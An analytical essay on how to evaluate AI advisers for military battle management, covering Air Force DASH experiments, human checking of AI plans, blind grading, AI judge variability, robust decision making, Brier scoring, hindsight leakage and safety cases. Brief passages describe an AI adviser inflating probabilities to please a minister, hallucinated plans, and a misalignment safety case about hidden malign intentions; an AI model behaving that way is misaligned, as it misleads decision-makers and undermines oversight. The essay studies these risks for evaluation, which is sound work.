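The US Air Force has tested AI advice since April 2025 in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try them in simulated fights.

In the first experiment, American and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI they decided seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the run with AI came second.

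The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons for targets, and the third, that autumn, about complete courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. Officials gave these results:

| | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| Third experiment | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% of plans viable for the best tool |

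The size of the speed-up depends on what one counts. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI produced plans at 400 times the human rate. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the project, put the second experiment's gain at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

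Officials also described the quality of those plans differently. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the tools were about as accurate as people, and that one small correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who works on the project for the Space Force, was more cautious and told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day.

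The 97 per cent in the third experiment is impressive, but it comes from the best of the tools that seven teams built. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts). Henley gives no figures for the other tools, and a commander using one of them might have had much worse plans.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained why the human figure was so low. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Some participants were junior, and the weapons data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures they normally use. People and programs received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, which the people often misremembered. The company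 with the best tool had also tidied the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could read them.

The comparison is still relevant because unfamiliar problems under time pressure are common in war. It is evidence that the best tool could help inexperienced staff with such problems, but not that the tool plans better than a senior team working on a familiar problem.

Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he said that on courses of action "we just grasped the edge". He also said that generating them is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13 steps and had an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each one right, the whole plan would be right only 67 per cent of the time.

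### Who decides that a plan is viable?

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, defines "viable" or says how many plans they examined. If the judges knew which plans came from software, their expectations of AI may have affected their marks. A viable plan is only one that could work, so the percentages don't show whether a plan was the best available or how it would do once the enemy responded.

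In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tools in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) calls the people using the tools "expert evaluators" and says they gave feedback to developers sitting directly behind them. This feedback helps developers improve the software, since users notice what gets in their way, but it is a poor way to grade the tools because users who have helped to shape a tool may be generous about its faults.

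One of them, Capt. Adam Sochia, said a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. The team had also had a week to practise. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data analysis was unfinished but that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

### What a human check adds

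Claude expects a person will have to check the AI's plans for the foreseeable future. How much the checking helps depends on how skilled the person is.

Suppose a general in Merrow faces a series of yes-or-no decisions, and an AI adviser is right about 80 per cent of them. When the two disagree, the general accepts 70 per cent of the good advice and rejects 70 per cent of the bad. If their mistakes are independent, the general is right this often:

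| General's record without advice | Ignores all advice | Follows all advice | Checks the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 85% |

The stronger general gains from checking the AI's advice, but the weaker one would do slightly better by always following it, because they would reject more good advice than bad. The weaker general might still be right to check if the bad advice could lose the whole army and the good advice would save only a few hours. But if a general and the AI rely on the same faulty map, they will make the same mistakes, and checking will help less than the table suggests.

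The second experiment shows how hard it can be to check AI suggestions. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Checking each solution for ten seconds would take about 50 minutes per problem, longer than people took to write their own plans. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager would probably look at only the first few. The share of sound solutions among those few therefore matters far more than the share among all 6,000.

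Advice is also hardest to check where people need it most. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The tool could suggest options he would have missed. But he also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so he might not notice if the tool suggested the wrong satellite.

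Some people reject advice without checking it. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Others may trust advice too readily. Battle managers told DefenseScoop that they felt more confident when a tool explained its ranking. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who began the third experiment as a sceptic, said her trust grew although some of the plans were only "about 80% solutions". Her trust was reasonable if she fixed the other 20 per cent, as she seems to have done by treating the plans as a starting point. But after a month of good plans, a tired officer might stop checking for problems such as cloud cover.

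An AI's advice is easier to check if the AI also reports how likely it is to be right. Suppose an AI is right on 95 per cent of routine questions and 65 per cent of unusual ones, and half the questions are of each kind, so it is right 80 per cent of the time overall. A general who is right 75 per cent of the time on either kind should follow the AI on routine questions and her own judgement on unusual ones, which would make her right 85 per cent of the time. To do that, she needs the AI to give accurate probabilities, or to give no answer to unusual questions. An AI playing a simulation has to give an order every turn, however uncertain the best move is, so its win rate doesn't measure whether it can recognise when to withhold advice.

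Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the latest DASH trials as they happened, comparing runs with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force now plans to test harder decisions, and Ohlund says future experiments will give people ambiguous problems that have "no perfect answer". Any expert can see that an infrared weapon is wrong for a cloudy day, but experienced judges may disagree about which plans are viable when deciding whether to hold back bombers in the hope of a ceasefire. A figure like 97 per cent will then depend on whom the Air Force asks.

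## What evidence would say more than a win rate?

The Air Force could measure how much its figures depend on the judges by having several people grade the same plans independently. Grading is one of several ways to test an adviser without counting wins, and each checks only some of the steps between a win rate and good advice.

### Grading plans blind

In a blind test, graders don't know whether a person or an AI system wrote each plan. Somebody has to put all the plans into one format first, because graders could otherwise recognise a language model's style. The graders should finish before anyone simulates the plans, so that outcome bias can't affect their marks. They can judge whether a plan suits what the minister wants and whether its reasons are clear enough to act on. But grading 100 plans would take 150 hours if three experts each spent half an hour on every plan.

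Experts can also agree by chance. Suppose two of them each call 90 per cent of plans viable. Even if they marked at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two experts agree on 85 per cent of plans, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their marks would be little help in telling good plans from bad.

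AI judges are much cheaper, but researchers have found that they may favour an answer for its position in a list, for its length or because they wrote it themselves. In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein (2026) tested how much freedom the judge has, which evaluators seldom report. He took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. Each player had stated the odds that an action would work. The adjudicator turned the odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded.

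Epstein kept the die rolls and had AI judges rule on the actions again. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to choose its own target, chose 12, and the same action failed. The judges also disagreed with themselves. When the same judge ruled a second time, this share of outcomes changed:

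| | Judge adjusts the rulebook's target | Judge sets the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Switching judges changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. An evaluator who wants consistent marks should therefore give the judge a fixed starting point before considering which model to use.

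Consistent marks can still be wrong. In this exercise, the rulebook started from the player's own odds, so a player who overstated them got an easier target. Totals can also stay nearly the same when individual rulings change. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. Anyone comparing plans needs to know which ones succeed, which the total doesn't show.

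Wargame designers have long worked on such problems. In one method, all participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates together. Small groups then use the median, so one extreme view has little effect on the result. Epstein also recommends recording the reason for every ruling and publishing how many rulings each conclusion rests on. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often that finding appeared. In his test, a wide spread of estimates gave no useful warning that a ruling was fragile.

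Epstein works with the organisation that created the exercise. He hasn't yet tested whether judges behave the same way when they grade written work. Their marks might be less stable for whole plans than for actions, because a plan gives them more to disagree about.

Even a careful panel can mark down a good plan for being unfamiliar. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators suspected a mistake, but it became the most admired move of the match.

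### Running a plan in many simulators

Analysts can run each plan in many versions of a simulator instead of asking experts whether the simulator is right. Steven Bankes of RAND argued in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) that if nobody can establish which version of a model is true, analysts should explore all the versions that fit what they know. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built on this idea with a method called robust decision making. Analysts use it to look for a plan that does acceptably well in as many plausible futures as possible, and for the conditions in which that plan fails.

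Suppose Aldia's staff don't know how long a brigade takes to cross the bridge under fire or whether an ally will join Borra. They compare a counter-attack with digging in, and the simulated win rates are:

| Crossing time | Ally joins Borra? | Counter-attack | Dig in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | No | 95% | 65% |
| 4 hours | No | 90% | 65% |
| 6 hours | No | 35% | 65% |
| 2 hours | Yes | 90% | 55% |
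| 4 hours | Yes | 45% | 55% |
| 6 hours | Yes | 25% | 55% |

The counter-attack has the higher average, 63 per cent against 60 for digging in. But the minister may want at least an even chance of keeping the town, and digging in gives that in all six cases, while the counter-attack gives it in only three.

The table is more useful than either summary because it shows when the counter-attack fails. The counter-attack works only if the crossing takes two hours, or if it takes four and the ally stays out. Aldia's engineers can time a brigade on a similar bridge, and if it takes six hours, the staff can drop the counter-attack without working out what the ally would do. Lempert and his colleague David Groves found a similar pattern when they applied the method to a water agency in southern California. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut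 imported supplies more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground.

People can still disagree about which plan is more robust. Some analysts prefer the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan in each case. The counter-attack wins on this standard because its regret is never more than 30 points, while digging in has a regret of 35 when the crossing is quick and the ally joins. A minister who mainly fears losing the town should ask for an acceptable minimum, and one who fears missing a good opportunity may care more about regret.

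A sweep of this kind tests whether results carry over from the simulator to the world. If it also varies Borra's behaviour, it tests whether they carry over to other opponents, though an adversary trained to find a weakness may search more thoroughly. Ten uncertain inputs with three values each make 59,049 combinations, but analysts can test a random sample instead. If a plan fails in 1 per cent of the combinations, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Running each of those 300 cases 100 times takes 30,000 games. That is cheap with ordinary software, but it would cost about $316,000 at the $10.54 a game that GPT-6 Astra cost in StarCraft.

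Researchers can vary even more in simulations where language models play the people. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) observes that open-ended simulations of this kind add choices about how the simulated people communicate and what they remember.

A sweep can't reveal an error that every version shares. If none of the simulators includes paratroopers, a plan can pass all 59,049 cases and still lose to paratroopers in practice. The results also depend on the ranges the staff choose. If they had left out the two-hour crossings as unrealistic, the counter-attack's average would have been 49 per cent. Success in six cases out of six doesn't mean the real chance of success is 100 per cent, because somebody chose which cases to run.

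### Scoring an adviser's forecasts

An evaluator can also test an adviser's picture of the world without a simulator. Every plan makes assumptions about what will happen, such as whether Borra will move guns to the river this week. The adviser can give each of these events a probability, and the evaluator can later compare those probabilities with what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

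Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasts from a crisis over Merrow might look like this:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borra moves guns to the river by Friday | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Borra closes its embassy by Friday | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

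The Brier score is 0.065. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability q and the adviser reports p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. An adviser that raises a 60 per cent chance to 75 to win the minister's approval adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its expected score each time. A win rate could reward that lie, but the Brier score penalises it.

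A minister also needs the adviser's probabilities to be accurate, which forecasters call calibration. If an adviser gives each of 100 unrelated events an 80 per cent chance, roughly 80 of them should happen, give or take eight. Checking this tests part of whether skill at playing carries over to advising, because it shows whether the adviser's confidence matches how often it is right.

Most importantly, forecasting supplies many tests. In one season in early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus scored 173 AI bots on 297 questions about real events, whereas no armed force will ever have 297 comparable wars to learn from. But questions about a single crisis provide less evidence than the same number of questions about unrelated events, because one misjudgement of Borra's intentions could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

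AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead that luck could easily explain. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot.

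Results from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction), support the same conclusion. In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on prediction-platform questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between the humans' questions and the AI systems'.

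Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises several objections to the benchmark. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, and it wrote the piece in the spring, when they still had a clear lead over AI systems. AI systems have since closed the gap, but some of the objections hold. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, and models that see market prices may simply copy them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A model advising a government in a secret crisis would have no price to copy, because no market would exist for that crisis.

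*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents without showing them market prices. The agents could search only material published before 1 July 2026 and answered 287 questions about what happened next. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the best three models scored slightly better than the market. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the agents on average did worse than a constant answer of 50 per cent.

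Some of the models' mistakes would be serious in a crisis, such as trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applying sound evidence to the wrong case. Accuracy also depended heavily on how much research they did. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without a search tool, but it read less than one page per question when it had one, and models that read more caught up with it.

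### Why a good forecaster may choose badly

A minister has to compare what would happen under different plans, but only one plan gets carried out. Suppose the adviser gives Borra a 30 per cent chance of attacking if Aldia reinforces Merrow and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't, and bases the advice on that difference. If Aldia reinforces, the evaluator can score the first forecast but never the second.

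Past crises may not settle the question either. Governments tend to reinforce a town when they expect an attack, so attacks may be more common after reinforcement even if reinforcing prevents some of them. An adviser that learned this pattern could forecast attacks accurately and still wrongly conclude that reinforcing provokes them.

Good advice can even worsen the adviser's score. If the adviser warns of an 80 per cent chance of attack, and the minister prevents the attack by reinforcing, the forecast has a squared error of 0.64. Writing the condition into the question ("if Aldia does not reinforce") avoids the penalty, but the evaluator then has to discard the question if Aldia reinforces.

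A forecaster also answers questions that somebody else has chosen. Good Judgment says that in its trials, AI systems struggled to write clear and useful questions on complex topics. If nobody at Aldia's headquarters thinks to ask about paratroopers, a perfect Brier score on the other questions won't reveal the omission. The score also doesn't show whether the adviser knows how many lives the minister would sacrifice for the town.

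### Crises whose endings everyone knows

Testing an adviser on history avoids the wait for new events, but a language model may already know the outcome. An evaluator could give a model the information President Kennedy had in October 1962 and ask what to do about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Because the model has read how the crisis ended, advice to blockade the island might come from memory rather than sound reasoning, as when the model playing Napoleon always invaded Russia.

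Telling a model to use only knowledge from before a certain date doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions, some resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but they didn't. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the specified date.

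Changing the names of the countries helps only if the model fails to recognise the story. A better test also changes the facts. If the evaluator gives the Soviet Union far more missiles in 1962, or gives Napoleon an army too small to reach Moscow, an adviser that reasons about the position should change its advice, while one that recites history will give the same advice as before. This test can show that a model is relying on memory, but it can't show that the new advice is right, because the altered crisis never happened.

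Recent cases avoid the problem if they began after the model's training ended. Wang and colleagues chose their July 2026 date for this reason. The evaluator must then keep later information out of the model's searches, which is harder than setting a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the American Electoral College works. Nothing in the article revealed the future, but it was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Wang and colleagues' filter blocked 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages in the runs that used only filtered web searches.

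The choice of cases can also reveal the outcomes. If evaluators pick only border disputes that historians later wrote about, most will have turned into wars, and an adviser that always predicts war will seem accurate. Evaluators would also need to include disputes that died down without war, which few people remember.

Historical cases can test whether performance in the simulator carries over to the real world. A case that includes the cabinet's real concerns can also test whether the adviser understands what its government wants. These cases take historians months of work, and even then they show only what followed from the decision that leaders actually made.

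### Advice on the record

Governments could also have an AI system advise on real decisions and keep the advice sealed until later. The system would record its recommendation, reasons and forecasts, and officials would decide as usual without seeing them. Bad advice would do no harm because nobody would act on it, and the system couldn't already know the outcome because it would give its advice before the decision was made.

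Something close to this already exists for political forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and written reasons from three AI systems, alongside forecasts from experts and the public, and tracks what happened. Readers can check whether a system was right for the reason it gave. But the systems don't recommend what to do about the events they predict.

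The main problem in judging a recommendation is that nobody sees what would have happened under the option not taken. George Ball's advice against escalating the Vietnam War looks good because the war went badly, but we don't know what would have followed an early settlement. His opponents thought it would hand South Vietnam to the communists.

Counting many decisions doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a government happens to do what its secret adviser recommended in 60 crises, and 54 of them (90 per cent) end peacefully. In another 40 it does something else, and only 20 (50 per cent) end peacefully. The adviser could look this good even if its advice was useless, because the two may have agreed on the easy crises and disagreed on the hard ones.

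Making small decisions at random can remove this bias. Suppose a border commander chooses between two patrol routes by coin toss each day for 200 days, while an AI system privately recommends one. The coin will match the recommendation on about 100 days. Because the toss doesn't depend on the weather or Borra's plans, those days should be no easier than the others on average, so comparing the two groups shows whether following the advice would have helped. The Kenyan trial of business advice used random assignment for the same purpose, but the owners in that trial saw the advice and decided what to do with it.

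No government will decide at random whether to go to war, but for decisions that large, a record of the AI's advice can still show whether its forecasts came true, whether it revised its advice when the facts changed, and whether it warned of a danger that officials had missed. Suppose it recommended bombing the supply towns and assumed that Borra's ally would stay out. If the ally joined within a week, the evaluator learns that the advice rested on a false assumption, even though nobody followed it. Building such a record takes years, and a new model may replace the old one before the record is long enough to use.

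### Should every AI wargame need a safety case?

Each of these tests provides only part of the evidence that advice is good, so someone has to combine the results into an argument. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for regulators to examine.

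Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin, who also led the 2025 review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, now thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions. A game can reveal that an adviser is dangerous, but a good result doesn't show that it is safe.

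His central reason is that language models can both choose what a player attempts and decide what happens as a result. He lists five ways this can go wrong, none of which would lower a win rate. In Merrow, a general who already wants to attack could claim that the game made the decision (decision laundering), and it might be impossible to find out why the model ruled as it did (adjudication opacity). The model playing Borra's president could start talking like a helpful assistant (role collapse). Rulings could push the crisis towards a war that neither player ordered (escalation through adjudication), or every player could overlook the paratroopers (failure of strategic imagination).

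A safety case for the Merrow adviser would need a claim for each step in the argument from its win rate to the quality of its advice, such as "the simulator's crossing times are accurate enough to rank these plans". An auditor could challenge the weakest claim. If five independent claims each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole case, Aldia would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each claim.

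That may be out of reach for now. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about an attempt to write such a case for AI systems in general, explains why. The speaker is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But nobody can rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model behave abnormally, so a high-assurance case is hard to write. A nuclear crisis is the kind of unusual context that might cause such a failure.

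One objection to this standard is that human wargames don't meet it either. Ugaki refloated a carrier, the organisers of Millennium Challenge scripted its ending, and officials cited the SIGMA games without anyone having to prove they were safe. A seminar umpire may not be able to explain a ruling and would probably rule differently a week later. If governments ban language-model games but keep relying on human ones, they might choose the worse source of advice only because it is older.

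There are some good reasons to treat AI more strictly. Players can argue with a human umpire, and each seminar game has a different group of players. If one language model runs a hundred games, it may repeat the same mistake in all of them and make it look like a finding. Designers of human games also have ways to limit such errors. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks, mention simplifying the game, testing a specific hypothesis, running it several times with different players and reducing the influence of biased rulings. Designers of AI games could do all of these, for instance by using models from several companies.

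But the poor record of human games is also a reason to audit them. In the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, for example, it would have been useful for an auditor to ask why sunken ships were returned to play. The fairest rule would be to ask the same questions of both kinds of game and check whether the AI version does better than whatever the government would use instead.

How much proof to demand should depend on how the simulation will be used. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* similarly argues that audits should reflect the claim, the openness of the simulation and the stakes. Matlin's rule covers anything that informs planning, so it would apply even to staff officers who use a game to think up questions for their intelligence service. A bad game would waste only an afternoon of their time. But if the minister uses the same game to decide whether to bombard the supply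 towns, an error in it could kill 10,000 civilians, so it is reasonable to ask for a full safety case.
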